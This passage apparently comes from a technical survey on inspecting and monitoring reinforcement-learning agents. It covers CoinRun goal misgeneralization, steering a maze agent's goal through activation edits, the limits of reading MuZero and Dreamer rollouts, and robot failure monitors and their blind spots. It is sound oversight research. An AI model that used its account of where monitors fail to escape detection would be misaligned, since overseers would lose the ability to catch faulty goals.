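To test their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that later layers could no longer use a chosen feature. If $\mathbf{h}$ holds the activations at one place in the image and $\mathbf{v}$ is the feature's direction, the edit replaces $\mathbf{h}$ with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{v}$$

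With $\mathbf{h} = (3, 2)$ and $\mathbf{v} = (1, 0)$, for example, the result is $(0, 2)$. The team made one edit for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. These are the percentages of levels that the agent failed, by cause:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
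| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits had the effects expected from the labels and little other effect. Collisions with enemies moving right also rose, possibly because enemies can change direction. But the blindness was incomplete, as the buzzsaw edit produced only about 39% of the extra buzzsaw failures that invisible buzzsaws caused. Repeating the procedure raised this to no more than about 50% without damaging other abilities. The network therefore had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the display had not revealed.

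### Interpretable features and varied levels

The team noticed that the features they could interpret corresponded to whole objects, which are also what the game rearranges from one level to the next. This led them to the *diversity hypothesis*, that interpretable features tend to arise when, and only when, training is varied enough at the same level of detail. They varied the number of game levels used in training, with two networks for each number, and two researchers independently rated the features. The averages below are calculated from the published results.

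| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The ratings were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75% interpretable. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

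Even if it is true, it does not solve the coin problem. The 100,000 levels had different layouts, but all of them had the coin at the end, as did the "new" levels used for testing. A network could therefore score well on both measures in the table without distinguishing the coin from the end of the level.

### Whether the inspection gave a warning

The published analysis did not indicate that the agent might ignore a coin placed elsewhere. Coins usually raised the value estimate and enemies usually lowered it, as an overseer would expect from an agent with the right goal.

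Hilton and colleagues' analysis of CoinRun contained a clue that the agent might have learned the wrong goal. Attribution sometimes had the wrong sign, and they suggested that correlations between objects could be the reason. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. They used this example to explain odd attributions and did not ask which object the agent would follow if someone separated them.

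Researchers later ran the same published network on levels with randomly placed coins. The network ignored the coin and reached it only by chance. On those levels, the display generally no longer showed the coin as raising the value estimate. The researchers used a slightly different version of the game from the one in training, which may explain some of the change in the display.

The attributions on ordinary levels could still have been accurate, because a coin can raise the value estimate when it appears where the network expects it. But they explained only the value estimate on familiar levels, and the overseer needed to know what the policy would do on unfamiliar ones. Hilton and colleagues were also trying to explain the agent's occasional failures rather than check its goal. The edits they report cover only hazards. Blinding the agent to coins might have raised doubts about whether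 it was pursuing them, since an agent that could still finish levels without seeing the coin would not need to be looking for it.

### A maze agent with two goals

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, started from a known wrong goal and looked for its source inside the network. They chose one of Langosco and colleagues' mouse agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares.

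The researchers first watched the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "it goes to the corner" would have been a poor description of its behavior. A statistical model using three distances predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was a short walk from the fork, close to the fork in a straight line, or close to the top-right corner. The researchers concluded that the agent pursues different goals in different circumstances.

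They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 *channels*, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. They picked out by eye 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test these, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice mainly by locating the cheese, but they carry some other information too.

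### Redirecting the mouse

Changing a single activation out of 32,768 could redirect the agent. The team set one point in channel 55 to a high value, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured reliability by the probability of each move along the direct path to the target, averaged as a geometric mean:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

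Here $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$, and $t$ is the number of steps. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. The score reflects success per step, so success over a whole path is much less likely. For a target ten steps away, a score of 0.647 means that the mouse would take the direct path without a wrong move or a pause only about 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰), and a score of 0.695 means about 2.6%. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach.

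Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The team inferred that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found, much as Hilton and colleagues' agent had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

A second method worked in only one direction. The researchers subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Subtracting it often had the same result as hiding the cheese, so the vector probably affects whether the network detects cheese rather than how strongly the agent pursues it. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to.

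The 11 channels relate to the goal the trainers intended. The team never isolated whatever in the network draws the mouse to the corner, which an overseer would most want to find and remove. They also never used the channels to predict the agent's choice in new mazes, so their best published forecast uses the three distances, which anyone could measure without inspecting the network.

### Agents built so that people can read them

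Some later work makes the policy itself readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, which trains a policy as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. In its case study, an agent crosses a grid with the lava always in the same place and the goal always at the top right. The researchers could identify the wrongly learned goal from the tree. They then trained a new tree on randomized grids, which it solved while remaining readable. This is the clearest case here of inspection detecting a wrong goal. However, the researchers chose an environment designed to produce this fault, and a small grid is much easier to describe in a few tests than a screen full of pixels.

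*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that an agent playing Pong can learn to position its paddle by the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the computer opponent constantly follows the ball. The paper proposes agents whose decisions pass through concepts that people can inspect. Unlike the CoinRun analysis, this method requires developers to build those concepts into the agent from the start.

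### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict agents' goals without looking inside the network. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and ran 100 episodes per pair to see which object it reached first.

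To find out whether these choices were consistent, they gave every object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If object A scores 1 point more than object B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. If B also scores 1 point more than object C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agents preferred in 89.73% of the other pairs, although training had never required the agents to choose between two rewarded objects.

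The agents' goals depended on their whole training history. Agents often still favoured features of their first target after training on a second. Brown and Young modelled training as gradual changes to a few hidden quantities, and used the model to predict an agent's preferences from the sequence of tasks alone. They report good accuracy, including for types of training sequence the model had not been fitted to. An overseer with access to the training records could use such predictions to choose which wrong goals to test for.

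Shape influenced their agents' choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The two studies used different objects and training setups, so neither result supports a general rule about which feature agents will follow. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained 100 agents with different random seeds on a simplified version of Langosco and colleagues' maze to measure how preferences vary between training runs.

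### Inspection compared with moving the coin

Changing the environment worked much better than inspection for finding the wrong goal in CoinRun. It needed only a way to move the coin and a record of where the agent went. The inspection missed the fault, even though it required access to the network and considerable expertise.

The difficulty with behavioural tests is knowing which change to make. CoinRun was published in 2018 with the coin in a fixed position, but Langosco and colleagues describe their 2021 experiments as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Moving the coin did not show whether the agent sought the wall or simply moved right, so they also had to make the wall permeable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but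 only under the strong assumptions that the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalizes perfectly, and that the observer has full information and can freely design new environments.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to reduce how much the overseer must anticipate. Their system explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving rewards, and produced two candidate goals that fitted its training, "get the coin" and "go right". A person could then choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. The method is proprietary, and it still needed levels in which the coin was away from the end of the level.

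Inspection could help choose the tests. Hilton and colleagues listed both coins and long walls as features and noticed that the two always appear together at the end of a level. An overseer could search such a list for features that always appear together in training, then build levels that separate them. Langosco and colleagues' comparison of value estimates with and without a coin would have been a quick first check, because it requires only altered images and the agent doesn't have to act.

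## MuZero, Dreamer and robots: looking at the futures an agent imagines

The CoinRun agent had no world model, so its overseers could only study what it detected and how it rated its chances. Some agents also predict what will happen next, and an overseer could read those predictions. How much they explain depends on how the agent uses them. If the agent compares imagined futures, or rollouts, to choose its action, the rollout it prefers is a *plan*. If it would choose the same action without the rollout, the rollout is only a *forecast*, which can be accurate and useful but does not show why the agent acts as it does. MuZero plans with its rollouts, while Dreamer learns from them in training and then acts without them.

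### MuZero's three networks

AlphaZero searches with the rules of the game, so a simulator gives it the exact position after every imagined move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a learned model. The resulting agent, MuZero, matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules. It also set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games. It has three networks:

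$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The *representation network* $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state $s^0$. In Atari, it compresses the last 32 frames and actions into a 6×6 grid of activations. The *dynamics network* $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction network* $f$ gives a policy and a value estimate for any hidden state, much like AlphaZero's two heads. The superscript $k$ counts imagined steps.

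To choose a move, MuZero runs $h$ once and then uses Monte Carlo tree search, calling $g$ and $f$ for each position it adds to the tree. It uses 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root of the tree, so deeper down the search can include illegal moves or continue after the game has ended.

Training starts from a stretch of a game that MuZero has already played. The representation network encodes the position at time $t$. The dynamics network then applies the next five actions that MuZero really took, without seeing the positions they led to. At every step, the training loss compares three predictions with the record:

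$$\text{loss}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Bigl[\ell_{\text{policy}}(\mathbf{p}_t^k, \pi_{t+k}) + \ell_{\text{value}}(v_t^k, z_{t+k}) + \ell_{\text{reward}}(r_t^k, u_{t+k})\Bigr] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $K=5$, and $u$ is the reward MuZero received. The value target $z$ is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the next ten rewards plus the search's value estimate for what follows. The policy target $\pi$ is the move preference the search produced at that point in the game. The last term discourages large weights. Training works back through the whole chain, so an error at the fifth step adjusts all three networks.

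### Why an imagined state need not resemble the world

None of these terms compares an imagined state with the state the game actually reached. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that hidden states are "free to represent state in whatever way is relevant" to predicting policies and values.

The robot on the six-square grid shows the extent of this freedom. Suppose it always takes the safe route from D, and its hidden state consists only of the number of moves left.

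| Square | Hidden state | Policy | Value estimate | Reward for the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | left | 7.29 | 0 |
| C | 3 | up | 8.1 | 0 |
| A | 2 | right | 9 | 0 |
| B | 1 | right | 10 | 10 |

Every prediction on this route is correct, although the countdown contains no squares, walls or hazard.

Researchers call a model *value-equivalent* if it predicts the same values as the real environment, whatever else it leaves out. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) stress in *What model does MuZero learn?* that value equivalence is always relative to a set of policies. The countdown is value-equivalent for a robot that takes the safe route, but it would have no basis for a prediction if the search tried going right from C.

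### Drawing the imagined boards

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, made the hidden states visible by adding a decoder, a fourth network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the game. They trained it together with the other three on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. The total loss was

$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d L_d + \lambda_c L_c$$

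$L_d$ measures how far each decoded picture is from the real one. $L_c$ pulls each imagined hidden state towards the one that the representation network computes from the real observation. The team set the decoder weight $\lambda_d$ to 1 for the board games and 25 for Atari, and used $L_c$ only for Atari.

The decoder reduced playing strength only slightly. The board-game results below are Elo ratings, where the version without a decoder is set at 1,000. The Atari results are average scores.

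| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 358.9 | 383.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,528.7 | 3,732.8 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The team compared one pair of models per game, so some of these differences could come from chance variation between training runs. Their networks were also much smaller than the original MuZero's, with two or three blocks instead of 16.

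For Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed legible for a few imagined steps but had blurred by step 20. The Atari pictures were worse. Even before the first imagined step, the decoder left out the ball in Breakout and drew blurry ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. Later in the rollout, the scores also blurred, and sometimes so did the paddle, the bricks or Pac-Man.

Guei and colleagues also plotted whole games as paths, with similar pictures close together. In the board games, a rollout that began at the first move stayed close to the real path throughout, but in Atari, only rollouts that had started five steps earlier did. They suggest that this is because training covers only five imagined steps. The search goes deeper than that, and they report an average depth of 15 steps in Go and Gomoku for a search with 400 simulations.

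Decoded pictures were also worse for positions from early in training, which the final agent seldom reaches. Some boards had extra stones, and some Atari screens were missing bricks or ghosts. An overseer would therefore get the least reliable pictures in situations unfamiliar to the agent.

### How the search copes with a faulty model

Guei and colleagues decoded a Gomoku search tree into pictures of the board. The pictures were clear for positions that could really occur, but blurry where the search had put a stone on an occupied point or continued after Black had won. An overseer might therefore use blur as a sign that the model has reached unfamiliar positions. On one branch, White completes five in a row after Black has already won, and the value estimate is correctly unaffected. In their tests, value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of a game, which helps explain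 why impossible branches do little harm.

The search also averages many value estimates. If the true value of a move is $\mu$ and the estimates below it have errors $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$, the search uses

$$\bar{X} = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

Errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.1 average to only 0.025 because they mostly cancel out. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 steps gave much smaller errors than single estimates did. In Pong it made no significant difference, because the errors mostly pointed the same way. Guei and colleagues argue that the search will still converge on the best move if the average error shrinks to zero. That condition is reasonable for Go, but their results suggest that it does not hold in Pong.

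More search improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because the model's errors accumulated. Schrittwieser and colleagues had similarly found that their Go agent kept improving with searches up to 100 times longer than those in training, while their Atari agents stopped improving at around 100 simulations. The Atari agents also played well when they followed the policy network without further search. In such games, an overseer who reads the plan may learn little about why the agent acted, because the policy network would often have chosen well without planning.

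### Futures that the agent would not choose

Guei and colleagues mostly decoded rollouts that followed moves from MuZero's own games. He and colleagues tested the model on other moves too. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. For a given sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the discounted reward in the real game with the model's prediction:

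$$\text{error} = \left|\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}u_{t+k} - \sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}r_t^k\right|$$

When MuZero's own policy chose the actions, the error was close to zero for short sequences and grew with every added step. The models were therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that produced their training data.

The team then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other games. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave inaccurate estimates of how well the better policies that the same agents learned later would do. A search cannot find a better strategy if the model does not predict that it will do better.

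To see what the model contributed by itself, He and colleagues removed the policy network's guidance, so that the search favoured no move in advance. They also replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with a perfect simulator. With the guidance restored, searching did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. Measurements in Cart Pole suggest that the guidance helps by keeping the search on moves that the model predicts well.

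This limits what an overseer can learn by using MuZero's model to test hypothetical actions. Suppose a driving agent always stays on the road, and its overseer wants to know what would happen if it swerved onto the pavement. The model was trained on hardly any examples of that, so its prediction may be badly wrong. But if the agent's own search considered swerving and rejected it, the prediction helps explain the choice even if it was wrong, because the search used it. Researchers have separately tested, in Sokoban, how well such plans predict what an agent will do next.

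### Dreamer learns from imagined futures but acts without them

Dreamer's world model does have to reproduce what the agent observes. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, present its third version, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a training curriculum. The main parts of the world model are

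$$\begin{aligned}
h_t &= f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) && \text{memory of what has happened}\\
z_t &\sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) && \text{code for the current image } x_t\\
\hat{z}_t &\sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t) && \text{prediction of that code without the image}\\
\hat{x}_t &\sim p(\hat{x}_t \mid h_t, z_t) && \text{decoded image}
\end{aligned}$$

Training reduces the errors in the decoded image and the predicted reward, and narrows the gap between $\hat{z}_t$ and $z_t$. The model can then imagine without new images by using $\hat{z}_t$ in place of $z_t$. From five frames and a list of future actions, it generated the next 45 frames of a maze and of a four-legged robot. The researchers supplied the actions, so this tested how well the model predicts the world but not whether it can predict what the agent would choose.

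Dreamer trains its policy inside the world model. The policy starts from states Dreamer has visited in the real environment and chooses actions for 16 imagined steps, and a second network estimates the rewards after those steps. Training then makes actions that led to high imagined returns more likely. Hafner and colleagues say that when Dreamer acts in the real environment, it samples from the policy "without lookahead planning". So Dreamer has a world model but is not an explicit planner in Chung and colleagues' sense.

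The robot standing on D could be built like MuZero or like Dreamer. If an overseer alters the network that predicts the next imagined state so that it places a hazard on the safe route, the MuZero version may change its move, because its search now finds that the route ends badly. The Dreamer version still goes left, because it doesn't use that network to choose its moves.

An overseer can still produce a rollout for Dreamer by letting the policy choose an action, having the world model predict the result, and repeating. The policy in the rollout is the one that will act, so if the world model is accurate, the rollout should be a good forecast. A rollout that shows the robot falling into the hazard is reason enough to stop the robot. But the rollout contains no rejected alternatives, so it cannot show what the robot was avoiding or what it preferred. And if the world model is wrong, the rollout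 may show a disaster that the policy would never cause, or miss one that it would.

The futures imagined during training, however, shaped the policy. If the world model underestimated the penalty for hitting the hazard at that stage, the policy could have learned to run into it. Developers who saved those rollouts might be able to trace the fault.

The forecast may also be short. *Dream to Fly* (2025) uses Dreamer for vision-based drone flight, again with 16 imagined steps in training. If a drone's controller made 50 decisions a second, 16 steps would cover about a third of a second. An overseer could run the model for longer, but would have to check whether its predictions were still accurate.

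### Whether the picture shows what the agent uses

A decoder might draw a convincing picture of something that the planner ignores. In the countdown model, each number corresponds to one square, so a decoder could learn to draw the whole grid perfectly from the number alone. It could draw the hazard too, because the hazard looks the same in every picture. An overseer who saw the hazard in the imagined future might conclude that the robot had taken it into account, even though the robot's model has no information about it.

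Training the decoder together with MuZero adds a second difficulty, because the decoder's loss pushes information into the hidden state whether or not the search needs it. Guei and colleagues varied the decoder's weight in Breakout, which gives some evidence on how closely pictures and play are connected. These results are with $\lambda_c = 1$:

| Decoder weight $\lambda_d$ | Average score | Decoded pictures |
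|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384.1 | mostly incorrect |
| 15 | 382.5 | mostly incorrect |
| 25 | 358.9 | much better |
| 35 | 359.4 | much better |

The agents with the worst pictures scored slightly higher, though the team found no clear trend across all its settings. A picture's clarity is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the plan behind it.

A decoded picture can also leave out something the agent uses. The ball was missing from the Breakout agent's decoded screens, yet the agent could hardly have averaged 359 points without information about it. Omitting the ball adds almost nothing to a decoder's error, because the ball is so small. If it covers four pixels of a 96×96 picture, it makes up 0.04% of the image.

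The objection is weaker for Dreamer, whose policy takes the same internal state as input as the decoder does. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the image loss or the reward and value losses from shaping that state, and found that performance depended mainly on the image loss. This shows that learning to reconstruct images helps the policy, but not that the policy uses any particular object in them. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that the image loss makes all the information about an observation pass through the internal state, including details that don't matter for the task.

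Researchers could settle the question for a particular object, such as a ghost, by editing the hidden state until the decoded ghost moves to another corridor, then checking whether the search's visit counts change. Mini and colleagues did something similar when they moved the "cheese" inside the maze agent's network. Guei and colleagues report no such test. Without one, the visit counts and value estimates in the search tree are safer to rely on than the decoded images.

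### Predicted futures as a failure alarm for robots

Robotics researchers use predicted futures for a more modest purpose, to detect that a robot is failing or about to fail. In many of these systems, the world model is part of the monitor, not the robot's policy, so its predictions are outside forecasts that can be useful even if the policy makes no predictions of its own.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, built a monitor for long tasks such as stacking six cubes. The policy proposes its next few actions, and a world model predicts the scene that will result. The prediction is a list of activations, not an image that a person could inspect. A second network takes the predictions so far, in order, and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. It is trained on attempts labelled only as successes or failures, with no record of when things went wrong. The monitor needs the camera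 images and the proposed actions, but no access to the policy's internals.

The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which the team set by *conformal prediction*. The basic method runs the monitor on successful attempts it was not trained on and picks a threshold that few of them exceed. For a target false-alarm rate of 10%, about ten out of 100 such attempts would exceed it. The false-alarm rate is guaranteed only if future attempts resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

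Zhang and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. In simulation, the monitor scored 0.94 on short tabletop tasks, 0.80 on longer ones and 0.78 on household tasks that averaged more than 8,000 steps. The best competing method scored 0.64 on the household tasks. For an overseer, a monitor that catches 78% of failures with false alarms on 22% of successes is very different from one that catches 96% with false alarms on 40%, but both would score 0.78. The team also reports results at the threshold setting that did best in cross-validation, which is likely to inflate every method's score somewhat.

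They then tested the monitor on real robot arms, using ROC-AUC to measure how well its scores separated failures from successes. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The monitor had the best result in three of four settings, with 0.93, 0.87 and 0.89. A version that judged each moment separately reached only 0.50 to 0.59. The measure uses each attempt's highest score, whenever it occurs, so a high ROC-AUC does not show that the warning came early enough to help.

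Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained a world model only on normal operation and treated high model uncertainty as a sign of failure. They also tried using its prediction error, the gap between what it predicted and what happened next. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, they caused failures by recolouring the block or reducing its friction, and both changes generally raised the model's uncertainty. They also used recordings from real two-armed robots handling cables in data centres. Their method caught 3.8% more failures than the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth of the trainable parameters. They warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a changed environment could invalidate the method's guarantee on false alarms.

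This monitor detects unfamiliarity, which doesn't always mean failure. It can flag a recoloured block even if the robot handles the block well. A robot that competently pursues the wrong goal, meanwhile, may look normal. The CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level just as it had in training, so a similar monitor might not have flagged it.

### Detection and false alarms on real robots

Tests on real robots tend to be small. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses ten failed attempts for each type of failure in a real-robot task, and 20 successful ones. Its scoring is usefully strict, because an alarm counts as a detection only at or after the moment the failure begins, and any alarm during a successful attempt counts as false. The monitors worked from recordings and did not intervene. With 20 successful attempts, even a monitor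 that raised no false alarms could have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

Other monitors read what is already inside the robot's networks. *FARM* (2026) trains a small readout of 33,985 parameters on the predictive state of a robot's world model, without changing the model, to test whether that state contains signs of failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) monitors features of the policy's activations that researchers have named, and does not use predicted futures. On a stove task, its best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm in eight successes, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. On a task with cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures, also with one false alarm. It caught all six attempts that failed on the second cup but none of the four that failed on the first, because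 those attempts stopped before reaching any state the monitor had learned. Its ROC-AUC was 0.84 on the stove task and 0.70 on the cup task. The 95% interval for the cup task ran from 0.49 to 0.90, so the monitor might have been no better than guessing there.

Even if it performed as well as it did on the stove task, the monitor would be hard to use where failures are rare. If a robot failed in 50 of 1,000 attempts, the monitor would catch about 36 of the failures and raise about 119 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real.

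An alarm also does not identify what is wrong. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, could describe a decoded prediction, such as "the cup will tip over". The surgical study includes a vision-language model as a baseline, but that model receives video of what has already happened and outputs only whether the robot is failing. Ward and colleagues list sensitivity to prompt wording, delay, and made-up or biased output as known weaknesses of language-based monitors. A description of a predicted outcome would be subject to these weaknesses as well as any errors in the world model and the decoder.

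A monitor could also block an action instead of raising an alarm. Such a *safety filter* would predict the result of each proposed action in the world model's hidden states and substitute another action if the result looked unsafe. The forecast would then help determine what the robot does, just as MuZero's rollouts help determine its moves. A false alarm would do more harm, since it would interrupt a robot that was doing well. To choose a substitute, the filter would have to evaluate actions that the policy rarely takes, and MuZero's model was worst at predicting the results of such actions.

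## KataGo and other agents: value estimates as signs of a plan

Many RL agents have no world model to produce a rollout, but most of them compute a value estimate. An overseer can log it at every step without training a probe or a decoder. When the estimate jumps, something has happened that the previous one did not allow for. The size of the jump is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the estimates before and after a move and $r$ is the reward for it. On the six-square grid, a robot that takes the short route from D starts with an estimate of 5.2. If it reaches B, the jump is 0.9 × 10 − 5.2 = +3.8. If it slides into the hazard, the jump is −10 − 5.2 = −15.2. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the two jumps average zero, as they should when the estimates are accurate.

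A large, sudden drop in the value estimate is therefore an obvious choice for an alarm. But the estimate is a single number, so it doesn't show where the agent is going, what kind of reward it expects there, when it expects it, or how big a risk it is taking.

### Two destinations with the same number

Suppose a courier robot with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$ stands at a junction. It earns 10 points for making a delivery at a warehouse three moves east or for recharging at a station three moves west, so both directions have a Q-value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Taking a third exit immediately earns 10 points with probability 0.905 and loses 10 points otherwise, so its Q-value is also 8.1. Someone who sees only the value 8.1 cannot tell whether the robot is about to make a delivery, recharge or gamble.

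*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues that wherever several policies are equally good, nobody can work out the agent's intended outcome afterwards from ordinary Q-values. In its example, an agent chooses between two states, each of which leads to one ending worth 2 points and one worth 1. Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, even though they lead to different best endings.

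Their proof shows only that a single value does not identify an outcome, and that the outcome cannot be guessed from what other agents with similar Q-values did. An overseer with all the Q-values and a simulator could still follow the highest-valued action from each state and see where the agent ends up. This simulation shows what the agent would do now, but not which outcomes produced the Q-values during training. Those outcomes may differ from the simulated one if the training data was unrepresentative or the environment has changed.

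### Belief maps

To keep that information, Yau and colleagues record it while the agent learns. Beside each Q-value they store a *belief map*, $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$, a table of how often the agent expects to visit every state and take every action there, with later visits counting for less. After each move, the same kind of update changes both:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &\leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl[r + \gamma Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\bigr]\\
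\mathbf{H}(s,a) &\leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma \mathbf{H}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state, and $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The belief map adds up visits, whereas the Q-value adds up rewards.

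For the grid robot going left from D, the finished map contains 1 for "left from D", 0.9 for "up from C", 0.81 for "right from A" and 0.729 for "right from B". Only the last of these moves earns a reward, and 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, which is the Q-value. The consistency theorem states that this always works:

$$\sum_{s',a'} \mathbf{H}(s,a)[s',a']\,R(s',a') = Q(s,a)$$

The proof is by induction. If the map and the Q-values all start at zero, the equation holds initially. Multiplying the map's update by the rewards gives the Q-value's update, so the equation still holds after every step. The theorem only covers agents that store their values in a table, in environments where each state-action pair has a fixed reward. At the courier's junction, the maps for east and west would show different places even though the Q-values are equal.

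The equation checks only one sum, so a map can satisfy it and still show the wrong places. In the grid, moving the 0.9 from C to any other square with no reward would leave the total at 7.29. The map shows the right places because of how it was learned. If the agent has learned something false, the map and the Q-value will contain the same error, and the equation will still hold.

That can help explain why an agent behaves badly. In a simplified version of blackjack, Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of hands. The poorly trained agent stopped drawing cards too early, and its belief map showed that it gave too much weight to going bust after a draw. Simulating the agent shows how it plays, but not this mistaken expectation.

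In the taxi game, the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Early in a trip, the map overlaid several possible routes, which narrowed to a single shortest path as the taxi moved. When the team subtracted the map for the second-best action from the map for the best, they found a case where two different routes were equally good.

In Cart Pole, the map was more spread out than the path the agent took. The team had sorted positions and speeds into 162 coarse bins, and they think this kept the agent from distinguishing starting points that lead to different futures.

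The method does not scale easily. For Cart Pole, the network for Q-values has two outputs, while the network for belief maps has 648. Neural networks also start from random numbers instead of zeros, so the theorem does not apply to them. The taxi maps from a neural network were similar to those from a table but fuzzier. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent. They suggest mapping a few human concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of every state.

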